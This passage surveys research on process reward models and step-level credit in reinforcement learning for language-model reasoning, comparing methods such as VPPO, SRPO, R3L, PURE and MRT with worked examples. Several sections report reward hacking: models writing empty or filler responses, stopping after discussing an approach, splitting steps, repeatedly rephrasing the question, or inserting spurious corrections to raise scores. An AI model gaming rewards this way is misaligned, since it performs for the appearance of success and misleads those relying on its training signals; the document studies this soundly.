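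In one of their examples, the model has to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. The first four of its 11 steps are right. In step 5 it divides the wrong way round and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6 for one runner's speed. Step 6 works out three other speeds more or less correctly, but gets a 0 because it then ranks the runners using 0.625. Step 7 repeats the ranking, and step 8 rechecks the division but makes the same mistake. Step 9 finds the error and corrects the ranking, so it and the last two steps get a 1. That makes seven right steps and four wrong ones. If every step from the first error onwards counted as wrong, seven steps would be wrong, including the correction.

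Yang and colleagues collected 1.7 million labels in this way and trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on them. They tested it on 800 solutions whose steps o1 and human annotators had labelled. Precision here is the share of accepted steps that are correct, and recall is the share of correct steps that the model accepts.

| Process reward model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
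| *Beyond the First Error* | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.634 | 0.972 | 0.768 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.523 |

The Qwen model accepts nearly everything, including many wrong steps, while the Math-Shepherd model rejects most right ones. The figure of 0.768 is less impressive than it looks, because accepting every step could score as much as 0.76. That estimate comes from another model's results, which imply that at most about 62% of the test steps were right. The new model also has an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same judge that helped label the test.

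Choosing among finished solutions avoids this problem. Given 64 candidates for each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems, the new model picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best of the others. However, the choice used only the score of the last step, which the judge labels by whether the answer is correct. This result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model scores repairs.

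In one of the paper's comparisons, removing the labels on steps after the first error from the training data lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 79.2% to 78.0%. Accuracy returned to 79.2% after adding enough solutions, also cut at the first error, to match the original number of labels. On AIME 2024, the full labels led by one or two problems out of 30. Most of the benefit seems to come from having more labels per solution, and there is little sign that labels on recoveries are especially informative.

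The rules did beat Monte Carlo labelling. On about a million steps from the same solutions, they gave 78.6% on MATH500, compared with 76.0% for hard labels from eight continuations per step. Producing those hard labels took about 23,000 hours of GPU time. When Yang and colleagues had two models continue the same solutions, the resulting hard labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as the solutions got longer.

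### One trace, four sets of labels

A single trace shows the differences most clearly. Suppose a model solves the 24 puzzle in six steps, including a sum that leads nowhere and an incorrect product. The Monte Carlo column shows the most likely hard labels if the model still has at least a 25% chance of success after each step.

| Step | Stop at the first false step | First significant error, rest wrong | Monte Carlo | Propagation and cessation |
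|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 8 + 8 + 3 + 3 = 22, not 24 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 2. Try 8 × 3 = 25 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 3. 25 + 3 − 8 = 20, not 24 | no label | wrong | right | wrong |
| 4. Try fractions: 8 ÷ 3 = 2⅔ | no label | wrong | right | right |
| 5. 3 − 2⅔ = ⅓ | no label | wrong | right | right |
| 6. 8 ÷ ⅓ = 24 | no label | wrong | right | right |

The second column strictly follows the definition in *AutoPRM*. The sum in step 1 is true, but it uses all four numbers, so the model can't reach 24 without undoing it. The definition therefore marks the whole trace wrong, including the solution. Monte Carlo labelling accepts every step, even the false product. Only propagation and cessation reject the two steps that depend on a falsehood and accept the rest.

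### When an idea fails without a false statement

Step 1 in the table asserts nothing false, so it is debatable whether it contains an error. PRM800K's instructions let labellers give the top rating to a correct step in a direction that eventually fails, as long as the failure wasn't immediately obvious, because the aim was to teach models to recover. A step into an immediately obvious dead end got the lowest rating. Labellers could reasonably disagree about whether the sum of 22 is an immediately obvious dead end.

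In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) labelled 237 solutions that three leading models had written to hard physics questions. They counted any false claim as an error, even if the model later repaired it or never used it, but they did not count proposing an approach, testing it and dropping it. A wrong calculation that led a model to reject an approach was still an error.

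People find the rule hard to apply, even though it is clearly written. In a pilot with six annotators and 18 solutions, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. They disagreed most about how to treat exploration, and the team settled its rule only after discussing the pilot. If physicists disagree this often, some of the mistakes that a process reward model appears to make probably reflect disagreement about where an error begins.

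Formal checking can mark a step incorrect even when it contains a reasonable attempt or sound mathematics. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into the proof language Lean and labels it by whether Lean accepts it. In one example, the model writes "As a first attempt" and tries n = 1 where it needs a number larger than an arbitrary N. It writes that 1 isn't large enough but tries to prove the bound anyway. Lean rejects that step, and both it and the next one count as incorrect. The label is correct for the false bound, but proposing n = 1 was a reasonable first try. In another example, a mathematically sound step fails because its translation uses a library result in a form that Lean's library doesn't accept.

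Some recent benchmarks outside mathematics judge each step after an error by what it depends on. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), on reasoning about sound recordings, counts such a step as correct if it retracts the error or doesn't rely on it. *BioPRM* (2026), on laboratory protocols, likewise doesn't mark every later step wrong because of an early mistake. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) rewards the quality of the model's reflection instead of labeling steps.

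Labels based on truth still miss the dead end in which the model computes 8 ÷ 3 and gives up on division, because no step is false. A soft Monte Carlo label might fall at the point where the model gives up, but a hard label would probably stay at 1. Yang and colleagues told their human annotators to count "incorrect reasoning directions" as errors, as well as calculation slips. Under that instruction, annotators could mark a bad decision to give up as an error, but they could also mark a sensible idea that happened to fail.

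### Scores that cannot recover

Some reward models build the first-error assumption into the score itself. In Conditional Reward Modeling, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose, a model estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first to enter a "wrong state", given that no earlier step did. The probability that the reasoning is still sound after step t is

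S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Every factor is at most 1, so the score S can never rise. Suppose h is 0.8 for the false product in the six-step trace and 0.02 for every other step. S falls from 0.98 to 0.20 at the false product and ends at 0.18, although the answer is correct. The reward for a step is log(1 − h(t)), which is −1.61 for the false product and −0.02 for every other step, including the one that finds the solution.

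Zhang and colleagues define a wrong state as one from which the reasoning can no longer reach the correct answer. A model that can backtrack can recover from almost any state, so on a literal reading the only wrong state is a wrong final answer. Step scores would then carry no more information than an outcome reward. The training rule fits this reading, because it lowers h for every step of a solution that ends correctly, including mistakes that were later repaired. The method gets useful step scores from Math-Shepherd's data because solutions there are short and rarely recover from mistakes.

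Even so, the score worked well as a training reward. Trained with it and without checks on final answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 77.8% on MATH500, compared with 71.6% using an ordinary process reward model. Expressions such as "rethink" and "let's check" also became more frequent during training. A score that can't recover after an error evidently doesn't have to suppress reflective language, perhaps because proposing a check asserts nothing false. The frequency of these expressions doesn't show whether the model was repairing real mistakes.

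Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the principle that a chain of reasoning is wrong if any step in it is wrong. Their model learns to locate errors from final answers alone. It predicts pₜ, the probability that the trace contains an error by step t, and combines the predictions into one for the whole trace:

p̂ = Σₜ wₜpₜ, with wₜ proportional to e^(pₜ/α)

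The steps that look worst get the most weight, and a smaller α makes the weighting more extreme. Using only the largest pₜ failed because the model learned to judge only the last step. With the weighted version, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 38.1 for the best competing method.

A repaired mistake misleads this method, which treats every step as right if the final answer is correct. Jia and colleagues tested the effect by replacing 20% of the correct training solutions with faulty ones still labelled correct, and the average score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. That amount of noise is realistic for tidy written solutions. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, 24 of the 154 solutions with correct answers (16%) contained an error. The share could easily be much higher in long traces full of abandoned attempts.

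For such traces, Jia and colleagues propose scoring only the active derivation, though they have not tested this. They represent the reasoning as a graph in which each result points to the results that follow from it. When the model retracts a result, that result is removed from the graph, and the reward model scores what remains. In the 24 puzzle, the predicted probability of an error might rise from 0.05 to 0.90 at 8 × 3 = 25 and return to 0.05 once the model drops that line. The sum of 22 would barely change the probability in either direction.

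This would recognise a repair without calling the mistake correct, but it requires deciding what the model has retracted, and models often move on from a line without saying that it was wrong. It is also hard to turn the scores into credit. If each step's credit were the change in the score, the false product would get −0.85 and the retraction +0.85, so the two would cancel out. Rewarding only the improvements would be worse, because the model could earn credit by making mistakes and retracting them.

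## Penalising the first wrong step in reinforcement learning

Credit based on every change in a step score fails when models make mistakes and retract them. A simpler rule uses the process reward model only to find the first error in a failed rollout, and treats the text before that error differently from the text after it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call their version Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO) in *Save the Good Prefix*. It is meant for cases like rollout D in the 24 puzzle, where GRPO penalised finding ⅓ as heavily as the mistake that followed.

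### Credit for a good start

The model numbers its steps as it writes. When a rollout ends in a wrong answer, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scores each step, and the first step to score below 0.8 counts as the first error. The steps before it are the good prefix. Before subtracting a baseline, VPPO gives each token:

- 1 if the rollout's answer is correct
- α if the answer is wrong and the token is in the good prefix
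- 0 if the answer is wrong and the token comes later

α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The baseline is the group's mean, in which a failed rollout counts as α times the share of its text that falls in the good prefix. VPPO subtracts this mean but, unlike standard GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes four rollouts of ten equally long steps. One is correct, and the other three make their first error at step 4. Each failed rollout counts as 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the mean is (1 + 3 × 0.15) ÷ 4 = 0.3625. The advantage is +0.64 for the correct rollout, +0.14 for the three steps before each error, and −0.36 for everything from the error onwards. GRPO without the standard deviation would give +0.75 to the correct rollout and −0.25 to every step of the failed ones.

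The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of correct rollouts.

| Correct rollouts out of four | Correct rollout | Good prefix | From the first error onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | +0.35 | −0.15 |
| 1 | +0.64 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| 2 | +0.43 | −0.08 | −0.58 |
| 3 | +0.21 | −0.29 | −0.79 |

The first row shows the clearest advantage over GRPO, which provides no training signal when every rollout in a group fails. On easier problems the mean rises, and in this example the good prefix gets negative credit once more than about 41% of rollouts are correct. When Liu and colleagues replaced negative prefix advantages with zero, average accuracy rose by 0.8 points for an instruction-tuned model and fell by 0.7 and 0.8 points for two base models.

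The penalty also covers attempts to recover. A failed rollout might make an error at step 4, retract it at step 5, and follow a sound new approach until another error at step 9. Every step from step 4 onward gets −0.36, including the retraction. If the new approach had succeeded, two of the four rollouts would have been correct and every step of this one would have got +0.43, so VPPO doesn't always discourage recovery. But attempts to recover have to succeed more often under VPPO than under GRPO to get a positive average advantage. An attempt that succeeds with probability p has an average advantage of p minus the baseline, so in the example p must exceed 25% under GRPO and 36% under VPPO. The threshold is higher under VPPO because the credit for good prefixes raises the baseline.

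VPPO also discourages harmless false statements. Suppose the model has a 25% chance of success whether it writes a true step or a false one that it will soon drop. The two steps have the same value, so in principle they should get the same credit. Under VPPO, the true step receives 1 when the rollout succeeds and 0.5 when it fails, an average of 0.625, while the false step receives an average of 0.25. A true but fruitless step, such as 8 + 8 + 3 + 3 = 22, counts as part of the good prefix and is not penalised in this way.

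### How much a good prefix is worth

Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 failed rollouts from the early training of Qwen3-4B-Base. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and these correct steps made up 34% of the steps on average. These figures rely on the process reward model, which agreed with OpenAI's o1 about the first error 60% of the time on a sample of 300. It placed the error too early 25% of the time, which loses some credit for correct steps, and too late 9% of the time, which rewards a real mistake.

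They then tested whether the model could solve problems starting from these prefixes. The model wrote 32 full solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, and then 32 continuations from the good prefix of each failed solution. For eight problems, all 32 full solutions failed but at least one continuation succeeded. Only one problem showed the opposite pattern.

This comparison gives the prefixes many more attempts than it gives solutions from scratch. A problem with 32 failed solutions has up to 32 prefixes and therefore up to 1,024 continuations. If a fresh attempt succeeds 0.3% of the time, 32 attempts have a 9% chance of solving the problem, and 1,024 attempts have a 95% chance. So some of the eight problems might have been solvable from scratch with the same number of attempts. We can conclude from the result that good prefixes don't prevent success, but not how much they help.

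Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about learning with and without prefix rewards. The model chooses between two options at each of H steps, and only one path leads to the right answer. With an outcome reward, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as 2ᴴ ÷ H, which is about 52,000 for 20 steps, because the model learns nothing until it finds the whole path by chance. With prefix rewards, the number grows roughly in proportion to H, because the model can learn the path one step at a time.

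The theorem assumes that a model that leaves the path to the answer can't return to it, so it doesn't cover backtracking. It also defines the good prefix as the steps on that path, whereas a process reward model mostly checks whether steps are true. In the 24 puzzle, the sum of 22 is true but off the path, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a detector that accepts it.

The practical gains are much smaller than the theorem suggests. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics tests.

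| Model | GRPO | GRPO without the standard deviation | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking mode | 42.9% | 43.3% | 44.8% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, and it shows a gain of 1.0 to 1.5 points. About three quarters of the 8B model's gain comes from one competition, on which its accuracy rose from 6.7% to 12.9%. When VPPO did divide by the standard deviation, it scored below GRPO on the 8B model. Failed rollouts with similar prefixes have nearly equal scores, so the division turns tiny differences into large advantages.

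The size of the prefix reward also affects accuracy. Accuracy was almost the same for α between 0.3 and 0.7, but at 0.9 the 4B base model's accuracy fell to 33.0%, below GRPO's. At that setting, a good prefix in the worked example gets +0.45 and a correct rollout gets +0.55, so the model gains little by finishing the problem correctly.

All these models wrote numbered solutions of at most 4,096 tokens, so the experiments don't test VPPO on long traces, where a model has more room to recover after its first error.

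### Penalising mistakes inside correct solutions

VPPO treats every step of a correct rollout as good, so in rollout A the false product 8 × 3 = 25 gets full credit. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) penalises such mistakes even when the model recovers from them. The penalty grows as the model masters the problem.

In a correct rollout, a judge model first looks for places where the trace acknowledges an error, for example with "wait" or "I made a mistake". It then finds the step that caused the error and judges the steps in between. The step that acknowledges the error counts as correct, so that training doesn't suppress reflection. Consecutive steps with the same label form one unit, which He and colleagues call a thought. A correct thought gets a reward of +r and a wrong one −r, where

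r = α × the share of the group's rollouts that are correct

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. A token's advantage is the sum of all rewards from its own thought onwards. Correct and wrong thoughts alternate, so their rewards cancel in pairs. Tokens in correct thoughts therefore keep the ordinary GRPO advantage, and tokens in wrong thoughts get that advantage minus r. The model can't increase its credit by adding more correct steps.

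With α set to 1 for illustration, the penalty works out as follows:

| Correct rollouts out of four | Correct thought in a correct rollout | Wrong thought in a correct rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | +1.48 |
| 2 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.00 |

On a hard problem, a mistake that the model later repairs still gets most of the credit for the success. The mistake's advantage turns negative once the model solves the problem about 68% of the time. When the model always solves the problem, plain GRPO provides no training signal, but this method still trains the model to avoid detours. Penalising detours more on easier problems fits the evidence that hard problems need more search, although accuracy is only a rough measure of how much search a problem needs.

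The rule is different for failed rollouts. The judge compares the trace with the short written solution that follows it. Thoughts that reappear in the solution get the full negative advantage because the solution is wrong. All other thoughts get zero. In rollout C of the puzzle, the abandoned sum of 22 would get zero and 8 × 3 = 24 would get −0.58. The method therefore doesn't penalise dead ends in failed rollouts, although it gradually penalises them in successful ones.

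The judge relies on the model's own admissions of error, so it doesn't have to solve the problem. But a model may then escape the penalty by dropping a mistake such as 8 × 3 = 25 without comment, whereas writing "that's wrong, it's 24" draws the judge's attention to it. Counting the admission as correct keeps those words from being penalised, but it doesn't remove the advantage of staying silent.

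He and colleagues tested the method on reasoning models that write long traces. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 50.1% on five mathematics tests after training on 700 problems, compared with 49.6% for GRPO after 4,250. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 67.2% after 1,070 problems, compared with 65.3% for GRPO after 2,000. However, before the update, the method discarded rollouts that received no step reward, so some of the efficiency may come from training on a selected set. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 4-billion-parameter one gave nearly the same results.

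The two rules seem to matter about equally. On the two AIME tests, the 1.5B model averaged 29.4% with both rules, 27.5% without the rewards in correct rollouts, and 27.2% without those in failed ones. The runs missing a rule also had fewer training steps, which may explain part of the difference.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) defines a more cautious rule called selective advantage. It starts from one advantage for the whole rollout, then sets it to zero for steps labelled wrong if it is positive and for steps labelled correct if it is negative. In the VPPO example, a correct retraction at step 5 of a failed rollout would get zero instead of −0.36, provided the reward model labelled it correct.

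Their best result doesn't test this rule, though, because training used only a reward model's single verdict on each solution. The reward model wrote an explanation for each step before giving that verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way averaged 47.4% on six tests, compared with 43.9% when a program checked the final answers and 44.1% when a reward model judged each step without explaining it. Reading the steps carefully may therefore improve a reward for the whole rollout, but this isn't evidence for giving each step its own credit.

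### Going back to the error and trying again

All these rules assign credit to text the model has already written. Another approach is to return to the suspected error, sample new continuations and compare their outcomes. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) call their version Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*.

For each problem, the model writes four ordinary rollouts and one more that fails. It rereads the failed one and identifies the first wrong step. Training discards the text from that step onwards, and the model writes four new continuations from there. GRPO scores the continuations against one another, and the update leaves out the prefix they share.

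All four continuations start from the same point, so their average reward estimates the value at that point, and each continuation's score directly estimates its advantage. This method gives the good prefix zero credit, whereas VPPO usually rewards it on hard problems. It also doesn't penalise the original error directly. The model is penalised for that error only if a new continuation repeats it and fails.

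According to Samanta and colleagues, the restart point matters because many points in a trace offer no clearly better next step, so restarting there teaches the model little. In their analysis, if one point in ten can be improved, always restarting at those points rather than at random cuts the samples needed for the method's guarantee to a hundredth and guarantees about five times as much improvement per update. These are worst-case bounds for an algorithm that always identifies the right points, which a language model can't do.

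When one trained model tried to locate its own errors in programming tasks, about half of its restarts came at or before the first error, as judged by Claude Opus 4.5. In those cases, at least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the prefix still contained an error. This gap is not a precise measure of how much accurate location helps, because a restart from the very beginning also counts as error-free, and errors that are harder to locate may occur in harder problems.

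In that 16.3% of cases, the model recovered from an error that was still in its context, and training rewarded the recovery. An inaccurate restart can therefore teach the model to backtrack, although Samanta and colleagues note that their trained models still write direct solutions.

They trained two models on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO gave the best result on seven benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and on six for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Restarting at random points did about as well as GRPO overall. But on new olympiad problems, the kind it had trained on, the Qwen model scored 25.5% after SRPO and 26.0% before any training. Its largest gain was on physics questions, from 26.6% to 45.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three runs. Random restarts also raised that score, to 39.8%. This pattern is hard to attribute to better credit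 for steps in mathematical reasoning.

The programming result is more consistent. SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times as fast as GRPO and random restarts, and its final pass rate was higher. The evaluation used the training problems with different test cases, so it doesn't show whether the model improved on new problems.

*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also restarts from the point of failure, but first has the model review its attempt. The model writes down what went wrong, how to improve, and which turn the mistake began in, then continues from that turn with this advice in its context. Training removes the advice from the retried attempt, leaving the original prefix and the new continuation, so the model has to learn to make the better choice without help. Like SRPO, R3L gives no credit to the shared prefix, but unlike SRPO it keeps the failed continuation in the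 group and gives it negative credit.

The method improved on GRPO in every case tested, covering three models, three interactive environments and six mathematics tests. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH500 was 65.8%, compared with 57.2% for GRPO. Finding successful continuations evidently mattered more than protecting the steps before the error. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the reviews and retries reduced accuracy on school-level mathematics from 72.1% to 56.2%. Removing the rule that leaves out the shared prefix reduced it only to 70.6%, and no other task's score fell by more than 1.4 points.

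Shi and colleagues also increase the credit for success, because they expect failures to dominate the update on hard tasks. They give the best attempts in a group a fixed advantage of 3. In a group of eight attempts with rewards of 0 and 1, this raises the advantage of a single success only slightly, from 2.65 under GRPO, but raises the advantage of each of four successes from 1 to 3. The increase is therefore smallest when successes are rarest. The change added 3.6 points on school-level mathematics, though possibly not for the reason they give.

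### Preferring a correction to a continuation

In SRPO and R3L, the model learns what to write instead of the error. It also needs to learn what to write after an error it has already made. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains these two skills in separate stages. Both stages use preference optimisation, which makes one of two possible continuations more likely relative to the other.

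In the first stage, the model reads a problem and some correct steps, and learns to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one. This penalises the first error directly. In the second stage, the wrong step is already in the context. The model learns to prefer a phrase that flags the mistake, followed by the correct step, to a continuation that builds on the mistake. The loss for each example is

−log σ( β log [π(c | h) ÷ π₀(c | h)] − β log [π(e | h) ÷ π₀(e | h)] )

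Here h is the context, including the wrong step, c is the correction and e is the continuation that builds on the error. π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of it, σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the preference. The wrong step appears only in h, so this stage neither rewards nor penalises it. Together, the two stages discourage the wrong step and encourage the correction, which VPPO can't do within a failed rollout.

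Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the full method raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on school-level problems. The first stage alone accounts for 0.9 and 0.3. Learning to correct errors therefore added 0.2 and 0.4 points, and some of that may come simply from further training. Adding GPT-4o's explanations of each error brought the total gains to 1.4 and 0.9 points.

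A comparison with two earlier methods shows why counting corrections isn't enough. All three methods started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 50.4% on MATH without further training.

| Method | Accuracy on MATH | Share of wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LEMMA, which imitates corrected traces | 48.5% | 49.9% |
| S²R, which combines imitation and reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 54.6% |
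| Two-stage preference training | 51.0% | 33.2% |

The models that flagged more errors were less accurate than the untrained model. One likely reason is that they had learned to write corrections whether or not they had found a real mistake. The preference-trained models can do this too. In one example, a model has to work out what percentage of a custodian's time goes on cleaning classrooms. It twice reports a mistake and then gives the same impossible answer, 250%. On the next try it finds the actual error, which was dividing five days' cleaning by one day's hours, and corrects the answer to 50%.

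### When step rewards train the wrong behaviour

Step labels can also damage training when a method adds up their scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the usual rule, which sets a step's return to the sum of the scores from that step onwards. The run collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. It had learned to write about how to approach the problem without solving it.

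In one of their examples, the model has to rotate a complex number around a point and gets the answer wrong. It discusses the approach in the first three steps and carries out the calculation in the other six.

| Step | Score | Sum from this step onwards | Minimum-based return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approach | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2. Approach | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3. Approach | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
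| 4. Calculation | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5. Calculation, first error | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6. Calculation | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7. Calculation | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8. Calculation | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9. Calculation | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With sums, the opening discussion gets a large reward even though the solution fails, and every step of the calculation gets a penalty. The model can get the reward and avoid the penalty by stopping after step 3. The labels are reasonable, but summing them makes it safer not to attempt the problem.

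Cheng and colleagues instead judge a solution by its worst step. Their method, called PURE, multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight before adding:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

Lower scores get more weight. As T approaches zero, only the worst score has any weight, so every step up to the worst one gets that score as its return and every later step gets zero. The last column of the table uses a softer weighting, with T = 1. All nine steps in that column have negative returns, and the first error gets the largest penalty.

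This version stayed stable for over 200 steps. It averaged 49.3% using only the process reward model, compared with 48.3% when a program checked the final answers. Combining step scores with checked answers on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. But most of the combination's lead over answer checking comes from one test, AMC 2023, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four tests, it led by only about 0.6 points. The evidence is stronger on two other models, where the combination led by an average of 3.8 and 2.7 points and the lead didn't depend on a single test.

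A rule based on the worst step does not reward recovery from a dead end, which leaves that to the check on the final answer. If the model writes 8 × 3 = 25, drops it and then solves the puzzle, the false product still has the worst score. The opening steps get the same return as if the model had never recovered, and the steps that find the solution get zero. The rule also penalises sound steps before the worst one, a problem VPPO was designed to avoid.

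The minimum delayed gaming of the reward but didn't prevent it. With step scores alone, the model began writing empty responses or phrases such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday" around training step 270, and the process reward model didn't mark them as wrong. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems stopped this. Another run combined step scores with answer checks but doubled the weight of the step scores. Some long, repetitive responses passed the check because they ended in correct answers, and training collapsed within five updates.

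Models can also exploit the way a method counts steps. When PURE subtracted an average score per step, responses with more steps got larger deductions, so the model learned to put everything into one very long step. VPPO instead encouraged the model to split its reasoning into more steps. It treats a long step with an error near the end as entirely wrong, but if the model splits that step, the correct part is added to the correct prefix and earns credit. Without a correction for this, average step counts rose sharply, and one problem took 26 steps instead of 4.

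Some rewards encourage splitting steps more directly. One formula in *ScalePRM* adds 0.4 times the share of correct steps to 0.6 times the verdict on the solution. A correct solution with two false steps out of six scores 0.87. If the model splits the four correct steps into ten, the same solution scores 0.93. He et al. avoid this by merging consecutive correct steps into one unit.

Liu and colleagues reduced splitting by withholding credit from the last part of the good prefix, a stretch as long as the problem statement, so that new small steps just before the error earn nothing. This raised average accuracy for the 4B base model from 34.4% to 35.4%, so more than half of VPPO's gain over GRPO depends on the correction. They also tested two other methods that used a fixed process reward model or an outside judge. Both gave every token in a rollout the same advantage, and both did worse than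 GRPO on the two base models. DeepSeek had similar difficulty when developing R1, and listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts.

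## Rewarding progress and penalising steps without it

A process reward model scores each step for correctness, but a correct step can still be useless, like the sum of 22 in the 24 puzzle. Some methods therefore ignore correctness and reward a step only if it brings the model closer to the right answer. They need no step labels, because they estimate closeness from the chance that a model would answer correctly at that point.

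### Progress from episode to episode

In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to long traces. Their method, MRT, divides a trace into episodes, which are stretches of reasoning that run until the model writes a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". To measure progress after an episode, they cut the trace there, tell the model that time is up and make it answer at once. The score at that point is the share of correct answers.

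An ideal model would have the highest possible score after every episode. Cumulative regret measures how far a trace falls short of this:

regret = Σⱼ (J*ⱼ − Jⱼ)

Here Jⱼ is the score after episode j and J*ⱼ is the best score that any fine-tuned version of the model could have by then. Suppose J* is always 1. A trace that scores 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 has a regret of 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.2. A trace that scores 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 has a regret of 0.8. Both traces get the same outcome reward on average, because both end with a 90% chance of success.

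J* is unknown, so MRT instead adds a bonus to the outcome reward for each episode's progress, Jⱼ − Jⱼ₋₁. The bonus is negative when J falls, so the bonuses for a dead end and a full recovery from it cancel out.

The reinforcement learning version estimates progress by comparing stopping with continuing. The model writes a trace and stops after a random number of episodes. From there, half of the new rollouts answer immediately and half reason further, and training compares each rollout's reward with the group mean. If immediate answers succeed 60% of the time and further reasoning 80%, the group mean is 70% and further reasoning has an average advantage of +0.1. If the two do equally well, its average advantage is zero.

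Before training anything, Qu and colleagues measured progress in a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy rose with each episode in traces with 6 to 10 episodes, but in traces with 41 to 45 it often stayed flat and sometimes fell. Long traces tend to come from hard problems, which explains some of this. But stopping partway through the same traces and taking a majority vote over several immediate answers did better than letting the model continue, so the extra episodes were a poor use of tokens.

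The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests after training.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | Length penalty | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5% | 55.0% | 50.8% | 55.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | not tested | 47.1% |

MRT's gain was two to three times that of GRPO, as Qu and colleagues report, but the difference is about one percentage point. The saving in tokens is larger, with MRT 1.2 to 1.6 times as token-efficient as training on outcomes alone.

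They also tested MRT on problems harder than the training problems. Llama models wrote a solution, identified a faulty step, then went back to it and revised. The 8-billion-parameter model could solve about 60% of the training problems within ten tries, but only about 30% of the test problems, which came from past AIME competitions. On the test problems, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO needed 1.6 times as many tokens as one trained with MRT.

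### Whose progress to measure

MRT's bonus builds on process advantage verifiers. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained these verifiers to predict how much progress each step makes within a single attempt. They argue that progress should be measured with a separate model, which they call the prover, rather than with the model being trained.

An outcome reward already gives each step its advantage on average, just as a single trajectory reward does for repeated attempts, so adding the model's own progress would only make the update larger.

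One simple prover samples K solutions from the model and succeeds if any of them is correct. If the model's chance of success is p, the prover's is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The table shows how much progress two steps would make under different provers.

| Effect of the step on the model's own success rate | Model itself | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 10% | +0.08 | +0.27 | +0.49 |
| From 50% to 70% | +0.20 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

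A stronger prover makes progress easier to detect on problems where the model is weak. On problems the model can often solve, the strong prover succeeds from almost any step, so its success rate doesn't distinguish good steps from empty ones. Rewarding that success rate rather than the change in it worked even worse. The model learned to rephrase the question repeatedly, because the prover could always solve the problem from a rephrasing.

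With a suitable prover, Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters became about 7% more accurate than with an outcome reward model, and needed five to six times fewer training samples. The best prover for both was a 2-billion-parameter model that the models in training soon outperformed. Useful steps received credit even in failed rollouts. This credit depends on whether a step helped, unlike VPPO's credit for a good prefix, so a correct calculation that didn't help would receive little.

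Counting training samples leaves out the continuations needed to measure progress. Qu and colleagues expected MRT to perform better at equal total computation but left that comparison for later. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since made that comparison for a related reward in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. They cut each solution at five points, sampled four continuations from each point and credited each segment with the change in success rate. The continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens.

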